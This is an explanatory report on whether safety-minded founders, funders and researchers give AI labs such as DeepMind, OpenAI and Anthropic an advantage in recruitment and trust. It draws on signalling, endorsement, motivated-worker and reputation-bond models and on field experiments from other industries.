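# How Safety-Minded Founders, Funders and Researchers Affect Recruitment and Trust in AI Labs

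## The AI labs and their safety-minded backers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. People who had publicly warned that such systems could do severe harm helped found, finance or staff all three. Researchers choosing between job offers, officials drafting rules and customers choosing a chatbot may think better of a lab because of these people. It is hard to establish how large this advantage is and whether it survives a change in the lab's priorities.

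A safety-minded backer is a founder, funder, director or researcher who publicly expressed concern about severe harm from AI before joining or supporting a lab. Several early supporters of these labs do not fit this definition, and a few fit it only partly.

### The three labs

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind, the oldest of the labs, in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to a staff announcement (DeepMind, 2019). They were aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, when hardly anyone in business took the idea seriously. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay drawn from Hassabis's biography, describes the early funding. Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference for AGI enthusiasts that Thiel sponsored, and gave up nearly half the company for $2.3 million.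 Through Thiel, Hassabis met Elon Musk, who invested $5 million and whose main concern was AI safety. By the same account, Thiel did not believe in AGI and probably just liked bets that other investors rejected. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1%. Among the founders, Legg is the one with a record of worrying about AI, and in a 2011 interview ranked it as the century's number one risk. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and later merged it with its other main AI group. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive after model delays and a string of departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Hassabis remains chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the unit, whose Gemini models have more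 than 950 million monthly users, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever directed research, and nine donors, including Musk, Altman and Thiel, committed $1 billion. Musk was the donor with the clearest safety record. SiliconANGLE (2015) connected the launch with his earlier warning that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", and The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* noted that he was also the principal funder of the Future of Life Institute. The founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) mentioned the danger in half a sentence and said far more about freedom from shareholders. In it, the founders also appealed directly to recruits, saying they believed the goal and the structure were right and adding,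 "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." Musk left the board in 2018, and in 2025 OpenAI became a for-profit company with a separate nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. The foundation still controls the business, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI now plans to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027 and is raising money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

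Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The other five were Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, who left OpenAI with them, is sometimes counted as an eighth founder, and Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found that the company has been inconsistent about this. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, and Anthropic (2021) named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other investors. The lab is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to balance profit against a stated public purpose. It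 listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, in the biggest share offering ever, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. It has more than 5,000 employees, and its market value was about $1.76 trillion after the first day but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month.

### Effective altruism and the safety community

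The same few names recur because the effective altruism (EA) movement and the field of AI safety developed together. EA is a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good they can. Its basic tool is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. By this measure, even a small chance of human extinction counts for a great deal because the loss would be so large. Members also consider how tractable and how neglected a problem is. By the 2010s, they had settled on global health, factory farming and existential risks, including AI that escapes human control, as leading causes.

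In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao (2025) describes how this produced money as well as workers. She retells a 2013 argument by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, for taking a lucrative job and donating the pay. If a donor can fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the donor would have joined, donating does twenty times as much good as working there. If half the good the donor would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway, the factor doubles to forty. Hao points out that the inputs are arbitrary, but the advice stuck, and a movement that gives it will contain both rich donors and people looking for useful work.

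The largest of those donors were Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2011 their foundation formed a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded by Holden Karnofsky, which became Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei. Hao cites estimates that spending on EA-backed AI safety research exceeded $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Part of the increase came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose exchange collapsed in November 2022. He also led Anthropic's $580 million second funding round, according to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

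The safety community is the wider group of researchers, policy specialists, funders and writers who work on preventing severe harm from AI. Many are effective altruists, though many others never were. After Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction, a good number stopped calling themselves effective altruists but kept the same friends and opinions.

| Backer | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
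| Elon Musk | Early investor | Co-chair and donor, 2015 | |
| Jaan Tallinn | Investor in later rounds | | Led the first round, 2021 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | | Grant through Open Philanthropy, 2017 | Investor in the first round |
| Dario Amodei | | Research staff from 2016 | Co-founder and chief executive |

A small circle reached all three labs partly because, in 2010, people had to think AGI was possible before they would fear it or fund it, and those who did went to the same conferences. The rest was deliberate. Hao reports that EA and safety forums urged readers to take jobs at the major labs, especially those that seemed most in need of watchdogs, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. A safety researcher may therefore work at a lab because they distrust it, which an outsider can't tell from the staff list.

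### Reputational capital

Reputational capital is the advantage a lab gains from what others believe about its character. A candidate might accept less money to work at a lab that seems responsible, for example, or an official might trust it more readily. Anthropic treats its character as a selling point. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observed that the company courts business customers by stressing safety, and quoted the founders' letter to shareholders, which calls Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization". Anthropic also treats its character as something it could lose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the share prospectus lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the business risks.

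None of this settles whether a lab deserves its reputation, which depends on what the lab would do if safety became expensive. A company could run careful tests for years, publish nothing and get no credit, while another could hire well-known people who worry about AI, ignore them and get credit it hadn't earned. The second case is a form of safety-washing, which means presenting a lab or its work as safer or more safety-focused than it is. Informed people disagree sharply about which company Anthropic more closely resembles. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants "a race to the top on safety". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". They cannot both be right about how Anthropic will behave, but its reputational capital with a given listener depends only on whom that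 listener believes.

Fame is also separate from a reputation for good character. Hundreds of millions of people use Gemini, but most of them probably have no opinion about Google DeepMind's character. Musk is harder to classify because he brought OpenAI both a record of warnings about AI and enormous celebrity in 2015, and it was his celebrity that put OpenAI in headlines.

Technical prestige is the hardest factor to separate from a reputation for safety, because the same people often have both. When Anthropic announced its first funding round, it described its founding team by their past research, including GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT; scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size; and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for the field. An engineer who joined in 2021 because of that list might have been impressed by the safety work or by GPT-3.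 The two are even harder to separate because, as Hao writes, scaling laws, code generation and the training of models on human feedback all began at OpenAI as safety projects and later made the company commercially successful.

### Kinds of association and their audiences

Founders have the closest association with a lab because they choose its mission and often keep control of the company. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a single special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. But founders who vouch for their company are praising something they built and own.

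A funder is less involved in a lab's work than its founders and researchers are. When Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, others could see that someone who feared AI had assessed the team and chosen to back it. But that judgement was about the team as it was in 2021, and the money stays in the company even if the investor's view later changes. A funder may also invest to gain influence over a lab they don't much like.

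Directors and trustees have formal power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. On paper this is the strongest of these assurances, since outsiders can remove the people in charge. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good-governance body and not an AI safety body, and noted that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If he is right, the trustees are independent but have only weak ties to the safety community, and an outsider who took them for safety specialists would be giving the company too much credit.

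The fourth kind of backer is the employed researcher. Researchers are the most numerous backers and see the work up close. Because they can leave, their staying is some evidence that they trust the lab, though their salaries and shares also give them a financial reason to stay.

These associations reach three audiences, which differ in what they know and want. Job candidates and staff know the most. They have friends inside the labs, they can read the technical papers, and once hired they can compare a lab's reputation with what they see at work. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and resigned that September over safety concerns. Governments have lawyers and testers, and they both regulate the labs and buy from them. An official may like a lab's caution when regulating it but dislike that caution when buying from it. For example, the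 US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The public, including users and small investors, knows the least about who funded whom, and a backer can affect most people's view of a lab only through news coverage or the company's own advertising.

### Why cause is hard to establish

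If researchers turn out to stay longer at Anthropic than at its rivals, its reputation for safety could explain that, but so could the money. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reported that some employees had sold shares privately even before the listing, and predicted that the offering would turn tens or hundreds of paper millionaires and billionaires into real ones. Few people give up unsold shares in a company headed for such an offering, whatever they think of its founders.

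Growth also attracts recruits, because ambitious people like to join whoever is winning. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that by August 2026 Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI on revenue while OpenAI's losses widened. The product matters as well. When Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, Mowshowitz pointed to weaker models relative to competitors, data-retention terms and possibly the season. That explanation doesn't involve reputation for character, though Coxon resigned in the same quarter. Google DeepMind's 2026 departures came amid model delays and a restructuring, so a comparison of its staff turnover with Anthropic's would also reflect those factors.

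A lab's commercial success can also attract safety-minded staff, because researchers who want to influence the most powerful systems apply to the labs that build them. The researchers' presence then looks like a cause of the success rather than a result of it.

There is also no control among these three labs, because each had an early investor or donor who feared AI. The comparison is therefore between more and less of this kind of backing, in a sample of three companies that shared funders and hired each other's employees. Watching one lab over time helps a little, but pay, products and leadership tend to change in the same months as the stated priorities. A clean test would offer two groups of candidates the same job at the same salary and tell only one group who the backers were.

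## Why a reputation for safety could attract staff, regulators and users

Outsiders can't tell whether an AI lab would hold back a dangerous model before the lab has one. Economists have studied similar problems, such as employers who can't tell how productive an applicant will be and shoppers who can't tell how long a washing machine will last. Their theories suggest four ways a reputation for safety could benefit a lab. The lab may make commitments that are too expensive to fake. People whom outsiders trust may vouch for it. Staff who share its aims may accept lower pay. It may also keep its word because breaking it would put too much future income at risk.

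### Commitments too expensive to fake

The theory of costly signals goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which supposes that employers can't observe ability and so look at education instead. In its example, one group of workers produces 2 and another produces 1. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Only the more productive workers get the education, because it costs them 0.75 to earn 1 more, while the others would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise. Employers then see that the workers with more education do produce more, even though the education made nobody more productive.

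The same reasoning applies to a lab that promises, say, to delay every release until outside testers have finished. Suppose the benefit of being believed, through easier hiring and readier trust, is 10, and the burden of the promise is 6 for a sincere lab and 14 for an insincere one. A sincere lab makes the promise because it gains 4 overall, while an insincere lab doesn't because it would lose 4. Anyone who sees the promise can then infer that the lab is sincere.

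Safety testing is a credible signal only if it costs a sincere lab less than an insincere one. Spence counted psychic costs as well as money, which helps explain why the costs might differ. A sincere lab would have run many of the tests anyway and values the lower risk, whereas an insincere lab sees only lost sales.

Suppose testing becomes cheaper, or lawyers add exemptions to the promise, and the costs fall to 3 and 8. Both labs then gain by promising, so both promise, and outsiders learn nothing. The signal also fails if the costs stay at 6 and 14 but B rises to 20, which could easily happen as labs compete harder for researchers and customers. A commitment could therefore stop distinguishing a sincere lab even if its wording stayed the same. If B drops below 6, even the sincere lab doesn't gain by promising, though it may keep running the tests in private.

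Spence used "signal" for things the sender can change and "indices" for fixed attributes, such as race and sex. A lab's founding history is closer to an index. It is hard to fake, because a rival can't change who founded it or whether they warned about AI a decade ago. But the history stays the same even if the founders change their minds, so it is poor evidence of the lab's current priorities.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished four ways in which a signal can be costly:

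- A lab ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon.
- It sinks costs when it pays at the outset, for example by building test facilities.
- It accepts installment costs when it agrees to keep paying later, for example through continuing verification.
- Reducible costs also come up front, but a lab can earn them back, as it might by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

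Anthropic initially held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. "Decoding Intentions" counts that decision as an installment cost. Anthropic gave something up by waiting, whether or not anyone believed in its motives. A public promise about the future requires almost no sacrifice when it is made, and it constrains a lab only if somebody would punish the lab for breaking it.

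Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, extended these ideas beyond deliberate promises. Rosenstock defines beneficence signaling as all the ways developers can show that their technology and methods are good for society. These include ethical principles, independent audits and fairness scores, as well as anything a developer visibly does or declines to do. A company can't choose which of its actions outsiders will treat as evidence of its character, and workers, competitors, consumers and regulators may each interpret the same action differently.

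Rosenstock judges a signal by how hard it is to fake. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which a slow gazelle can't imitate. By contrast, harmless frogs copy the bright colours that poisonous frogs use as a warning. A signal that is easy to copy can still be reliable if sending it requires a sacrifice. Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor had earlier modelled players who could apologise after cheating a partner, and found that cooperation could evolve if the apology either required a sacrifice or was hard to fake. The players also had to meet repeatedly, and some had to be willing to accept an apology from the start. An official who deals with the same lab for years fits those conditions better than someone choosing a chatbot for the first time.

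Rosenstock also pointed out that a company's ethical principles may be useless as a guide to what it will do, even if the people who wrote them are sincere. This is a serious problem for any lab that relies on its backers' sincerity, because a researcher can genuinely fear AI while someone else decides whether to release a model.

### Trust in the people behind a lab

Few users could say how much a lab gives up by committing to testing, and many officials couldn't either. They can more easily find out who founded, funded or works at the lab. Choi and Peitz, who modelled suppliers whose reputations are at stake when they choose whom to sell to, cite earlier research on retailers that use their good name to vouch for a manufacturer's product. A respected shop that stocks bad goods loses customers, so its willingness to stock an unknown brand is some evidence that the brand is good. The argument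 assumes that the endorser knows more than the audience and would suffer for being wrong.

Financial ties can remove most of an endorsement's value as evidence, even if the endorser is no less honest. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is careful, and a well-known safety researcher would join 80% of careful labs and 20% of careless ones. If the outsider hears that the researcher has joined, they should raise their estimate to 80%. But if the salary and shares were attractive enough that the researcher would also join 60% of careless labs, the same news should raise the estimate only to 57%.

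Several endorsements are weaker evidence than they seem if the endorsers rely on each other. A second researcher who independently reached the same judgement would raise the outsider's estimate from 80% to 94%. If the second joined only because the first had, the estimate should stay at 80%. The early backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended the same conferences and had funders and friends in common, so a long list of their names is weaker evidence than an equally long list of people who didn't know each other.

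An endorser may also lend credibility without intending to. Rosenstock described how developers can "launder" signals through academic or government channels, sometimes by accident. People expect scholars and officials to try to inform them, and may extend that trust to claims from a company with something to sell. A safety researcher who joins a lab to watch it closely can similarly lend it credibility.

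If endorsement matters, it probably matters most to people who can't assess a lab for themselves. A famous name would probably impress a user or a new graduate more than it would impress a senior researcher with friends at the lab. If the lab's priorities changed, these less informed people would probably keep trusting it until an endorser publicly objected or left, because they couldn't tell if a backer had quietly lost faith.

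### Staff who share the mission

Some workers care about what their employer achieves as well as what it pays them. Besley and Ghatak (2005) modelled such workers in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, citing doctors, judges and soldiers as examples. In the model, a project succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort, e, is the probability that it succeeds. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a low fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds.

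Let π be the value of success to the employer, θ the satisfaction the worker takes in it, and b the bonus the employer offers. The worker chooses effort e = b + θ, so satisfaction and money are perfect substitutes as motives. If the worker has no attractive alternative, the employer does best by offering b = (π − θ)/2, or no bonus if the worker cares about success more than the employer does.

Suppose π is 0.6. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and puts in effort of 0.3. A worker whose θ is 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and puts in effort of 0.4. Before paying the fixed wage, the employer expects a profit of 0.09 from the indifferent worker and 0.16 from the motivated one. If the employer then abandons the mission and θ falls to zero, it has to raise the motivated worker's bonus from 0.2 to 0.3, and effort still falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

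AI researchers have attractive alternatives, and the model allows for this. Once outside offers are good enough, they determine what the employer must provide, and the employer can subtract only θ from the bonus. A lab with an appealing mission might therefore pay very high salaries and still pay less than its staff could earn elsewhere for the same work. Nobody can tell whether it does from the salaries alone.

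Besley and Ghatak also assumed that motivated people disagree about missions. A researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe and one who wants to build superintelligence first may both work long hours for less money, but not necessarily at the same lab. Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic appeals to both desires, because its recruits can build something extraordinarily powerful while thinking of themselves as the people careful enough to do it. He credited the company with "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business", and contrasted it with OpenAI, which had internal conflicts after ChatGPT's success and lost many people to Anthropic.

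Thompson believes that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, and this worries him. In his view, brilliant people who are sure they know what humanity needs have a bad record, because faith in their own good intentions lets them justify harmful actions. He thinks the danger is greater when they are building superintelligence. If the staff are equally sincere, few may resign over a change that outsiders see as a betrayal, because employees who think their lab must stay ahead for everyone's sake can accept a weaker safeguard as part of the mission. The θ in the model depends on what the staff believe the mission is, which outsiders may have misread.

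A workforce chosen for its beliefs is also harder to redirect. Besley and Ghatak found that close matching raises productivity but makes an organisation resistant to change, and that staff lose motivation when someone imposes a new mission on them. An employer can reduce the problem by choosing a mission partway between its own preference and its workers'. It can also reassure recruits by appointing trustees to guard against "mission drift", which is close to the purpose of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In a lecture, Ghatak (2026) noted that organisations with missions compete for consumers, donors and investors as well as workers. The case for applying the model to chatbot users is weaker, though, because users contribute no effort and may never think about the mission.

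### Reputation as a bond

Unlike Spence's job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, a leading lab deals year after year with the same regulators, large customers and pool of researchers, who can punish it for breaking a promise. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this threat is enough to make a company keep promises that no court will enforce. They assumed that its managers care only about wealth and "place no value on honesty per se".

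Their main result is that a company will keep its promises about quality only if being trusted earns it extra income. A company that sells high-quality goods at cost loses nothing by cheating, so it will always cheat. If trust lets it charge more, it would lose that extra income by breaking its word.

Suppose a lab gains R a year from being trusted and discounts future income at a yearly rate of r. If that benefit continues indefinitely, it is worth R/r today. The lab will keep a safety promise as long as R/r is greater than the one-off gain from breaking it. If R is $200 million and r is 20%, the reputation is worth $1 billion, so the lab would turn down a gain of $500 million but break the promise for $3 billion. To keep the promise when offered $3 billion, it would need to earn more than $600 million a year from being trusted.

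The discount rate is high for a company that may run out of money and, in effect, for leaders who expect AI to transform the economy so soon that today's reputations will stop mattering. If only the next three years of benefits count, the same $200 million a year is worth about $421 million instead of $1 billion. Believing that powerful AI is close, as many safety-minded founders do, therefore weakens one financial reason to keep a promise.

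These figures assume that everyone notices a breach. If there is only a 50% chance that outsiders find out, the expected loss falls from $1 billion to $500 million, so a gain of $700 million would now make breaking the promise profitable. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) shows that if buyers fail to observe true quality with probability γ, the effect is like raising the discount rate from r to r/(1 − γ). With γ at 50%, a rate of 20% becomes 40%, which again makes the reputation worth $500 million. Shapiro's example of a quality that buyers struggle to judge, even after the purchase, was a product's safety features.

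A delay in noticing lower quality has a similar effect. A company can cut quality and keep charging the old price until customers notice, which Shapiro called "milking" its reputation. The longer they take, the more the company earns. A lab could do the same by moving researchers from safety work to products while still recruiting on its old reputation. Its staff would probably notice within weeks, officials might notice when they next tested a model, and most users might never notice. The bond should therefore be strongest for promises that employees can check.

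Shapiro also considered a legal minimum standard for quality. Raising it reduces what a company can gain by cutting quality to the minimum, but it also reduces the value of a good reputation. Similarly, a law requiring every AI lab to test its models thoroughly would remove part of the advantage of a lab that already does so voluntarily. If such a lab supports the law, that is some evidence of sincerity, unless it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more.

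The gain from breaking a promise, G, can also outgrow the benefit of being trusted. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* observed that a binding commitment in force when Anthropic was worth $183 billion was gone by the time it was worth $380 billion. This fits a rising G, but the benefit of being trusted probably rose as well, and the promise weakens only if G grows faster.

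### Safety research and safety-washing

Concern for its reputation might also change what a lab does. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) named reputation as one of three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research, along with complying with regulation and making its products more useful. They argued that a better reputation would probably help a company attract talent and customers, and that the research itself might prevent an accident that would damage its reputation. They deliberately left out the values of founders and staff, because it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of research and because companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

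Their evidence for the link to hiring and sales is thin. They cited surveys in which most people were concerned about AI's risks and supported safety efforts, but a worried person may still choose the chatbot that works best. They also classified 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about making better use of human feedback in training, which helps stop chatbots from insulting users. None was about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. This pattern is consistent with companies favouring research that protects their image, but also with companies favouring research that improves their products, since training on human feedback does both.

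The safety-washing objection is that if outsiders reward a lab for looking safe, it will spend its money on looking safe. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, modelled the term on greenwashing, the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl's example is the oil company Chevron, which spends little on its two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, for presenting general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

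Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, listed tactics that are harder to spot than a false claim, such as concentrating on whichever idea of safety is most convenient or blurring safety together with other attractive qualities. Vaintrob argued that a company that already gets credit for safety has less reason to do the work, and that people who want to reduce the danger may take jobs that increase it. One person who replied to the essay complained that the safety community had been "far too placated" by safety teams at the big labs. On this view, safety-minded employees are useful to a lab partly because their presence keeps its best-informed critics quiet.

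Costly signals are supposed to prevent deception, but once people reward a signal, companies look for easier ways to produce it. Rosenstock compares the problem to a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Deception can also persist if it is small enough. A customer who receives 2 kilograms of rice in a 5-kilogram bag will stop trusting the seller, but may not notice a package that shrinks slightly every year. A lab could similarly keep most of its reputation for safety while dropping one requirement from its safety policy at each revision.

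Defenders of public commitments reply that even a false image creates expectations. A lab that advertises its caution attracts people who care about caution, and gives them statements to quote when it acts less carefully. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes how, after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause under certain conditions, outside critics quoted an employee's earlier insistence that the commitment was clear. Mowshowitz accepted that the change might have been right but still argued that Anthropic should face consequences, because people had relied on the promise. Scholl's essay makes the milder concession that greenwashing often does some good.

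The bond model supports part of this reply. An insincere lab that has fooled everyone still earns R, and will behave well to protect it for as long as R/r exceeds G. But the reply fails once G is large enough, and the largest gains may come with the most dangerous models. The image must also be specific, because employees can hold a lab to a promise to finish a particular test before release but can do very little with a statement that it takes safety seriously. They must also be willing to use what leverage they have, at some risk to their jobs and perhaps to the value of their shares.

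### Predictions for a change in priorities

The four mechanisms can operate together, but they differ on who should react first when a lab puts less weight on safety.

| Mechanism | What it assumes | What should happen when priorities change |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signals | The commitment costs an insincere lab more than being believed is worth | Informed outsiders lose trust when the lab drops an expensive commitment, and cheap new promises don't restore it |
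| Endorsement | The endorser knows more than the audience and has something to lose | Users and officials keep trusting the lab until a known backer objects or leaves in public |
| Shared mission | Staff care what the lab achieves and see that its aims have changed | Motivated staff leave, work less hard or need more pay, while those who came for the money stay |
| Reputation as a bond | Outsiders notice a breach and punish it | The lab breaks its promise once the gain exceeds the expected loss, and its advantage shrinks only as people find out |

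## Experiments and studies from other industries

Researchers can isolate parts of these mechanisms by telling some people about an employer's good works, or about who finances it, and telling others nothing. Economists have done this with data-entry workers and people looking for start-up jobs, and psychologists have measured what people think of hypocrites in short stories. None of the studies below involved an AI lab or measured trust after a lab made or withdrew a safety pledge. The best of them are still useful because they change only one message.

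### Lower pay for a better employer

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do tiny tasks for small payments. Workers answered a few questions and then waited about 15 seconds to hear if they were eligible for more work. During the wait, 342 read about the company's charitable giving and 92 read nothing extra. All then stated which payments, from nothing up to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute image task. Burbano picked a payment at random and gave the task only to people who had agreed to that amount, so nobody could gain by claiming to need more than they did.

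Workers who had read about the giving wanted at least 14.0 cents on average, and the others wanted 15.8. The difference is about 11%, and chance alone would produce one that large roughly 6% of the time. The effect was much bigger among workers whose past clients had approved all their work. Without the message, these workers wanted about 7 cents more than everyone else, and the message removed about 6 cents of that gap. This is the most interesting result for a lab that competes for a few outstanding people, but it depends on roughly two dozen top-rated workers in the control group.

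Burbano's follow-up survey pointed to self-interest as a reason workers asked for less, whereas in the shared-mission model people accept lower pay because they care about the cause. Workers who took the giving as a sign that the company would treat its staff well wanted 3 to 4 cents less than those who didn't, while feeling good about the programme made no significant difference. These are only correlations, but they suggest that someone with no interest in charity may still prefer a charitable employer because it seems less likely to cheat them. Similarly, an engineer with no opinion about AI risk might assume that a lab which keeps its promises to the public will also keep its promises to staff.

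For a second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for larger freelance jobs. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, which was 44% less than the $131 average among those who hadn't read this. The sample was only 79 people, though. Controlling for the applicants' characteristics reduces the gap from $57 to $49, and dropping the top and bottom 2% of bids as well reduces it to $33. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, so social responsibility may not explain all of the remaining gap.

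The start-up offered no evidence of its good intentions, and a company without them could have made the same statement just as easily, so in Spence's model applicants could learn nothing from it. They seem to have lowered their bids anyway. This is some evidence that job candidates don't see through safety-washing, although people bidding for a job worth about $100 have little reason to investigate the employer.

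### More applicants, and better ones

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a working data company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They emailed details to 1,103 people who had expressed interest. Each email offered a randomly chosen wage of either $11 or $15 an hour. About half the emails included four extra sentences explaining that the company served some charities at cost because it wanted to help them make the world better. The table shows the share of each group that applied.

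| Email | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| With the four extra sentences | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The extra sentences raised the application rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with 11 points for another $4 an hour. Hedblom and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 8.0 to 8.7 points for the sentences' effect, which is far too narrow for a sample of this size. The standard errors they report for the four groups imply an interval of about 3.5 to 13 points. So the sentences probably attracted applicants, but their effect may have been equivalent to anywhere from about $1 to $5 an hour in extra pay.

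The company hired 170 of the applicants to record details from Google Street View images, working from home over ten days. The economists estimated that people who had received the charitable message took 15% less time per image than those who hadn't. They were also slightly more accurate, though they worked about 20 minutes less per day. Recruits who had received both the message and the higher wage were even faster, and the gain was larger than the two separate effects combined, so money and mission seem to reinforce each other. Hedblom and colleagues calculated that a company with at least 411 such workers could recover the $1 million a year it spent on good works through better recruits alone.

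They also tested how the message affected people already on the job. On alternate days, the login screen told every worker that the day's client was a nonprofit that the company charged at cost. On those days, workers took 24% less time per image and spent 43% less paid time idle between images, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The good works had two effects: they attracted better workers and made existing ones work harder. A lab that abandoned its mission might lose the extra effort almost immediately but keep the better recruits for as long as they stayed. Its output could hold up for some time after its staff stopped believing in it, and outsiders who judged the lab by its products would not notice the change.

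### A well-known name on a start-up

A charitable programme is quite different from a safety-minded backer. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) analyses the closest experiment on backers. In early 2020 AngelList Talent, a job site for start-ups, began adding badges such as "Same Investor as Amazon" to companies with a top venture capital investor. Only a random half of users could see the badges.

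The sample covered 8,187 users and 15,221 searches. The badge made people 30% more likely to click on a company and 67% more likely to submit an application. Applications were rare, so the 67% increase amounts to only 0.29 percentage points. Another badge, for companies that had recently raised money, had no detectable effect, so people weren't simply clicking on any company with a badge. Well-qualified candidates responded as strongly as the others. The effect was larger for younger companies, which are harder to assess.

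Bernstein and colleagues describe this as investors adding value passively, by attaching their names. Jaan Tallinn's name might have done the same for Anthropic in 2021. But the badge showed job seekers that an investor had once picked Amazon, which is evidence that the new company might succeed too. Start-up jobs often come with shares, and the site's listings included a range for them, so applicants could have responded to the badge purely for the money. The experiment is good evidence that a funder's name can help with recruitment, but it did not test the effect of a funder known mainly for worrying about AI safety.

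Endorsements may also lose their value as a company ages. Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999), in *Interorganizational endorsements and the performance of entrepreneurial ventures*, studied the business partners of young companies. Their sample was 301 venture-backed biotechnology companies, according to Chicago Booth's *Building a Name*, and those with prominent partners performed better than comparable companies without them. The measures included how soon a company went public and its value at that point.

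A company's partners mattered more when outsiders knew less about it. Invitron went public before it was three years old, and the researchers estimated with a statistical model that Monsanto's stake raised its market value by 91%. Cytogen went public at six with a similarly respected partner, American Cyanamid, and the estimated gain was less than 1%. Partners weren't assigned at random, so Monsanto may simply have been good at spotting promising companies. Large drug companies also help their partners with regulators and sales, so some of the benefit probably didn't come from reputation.

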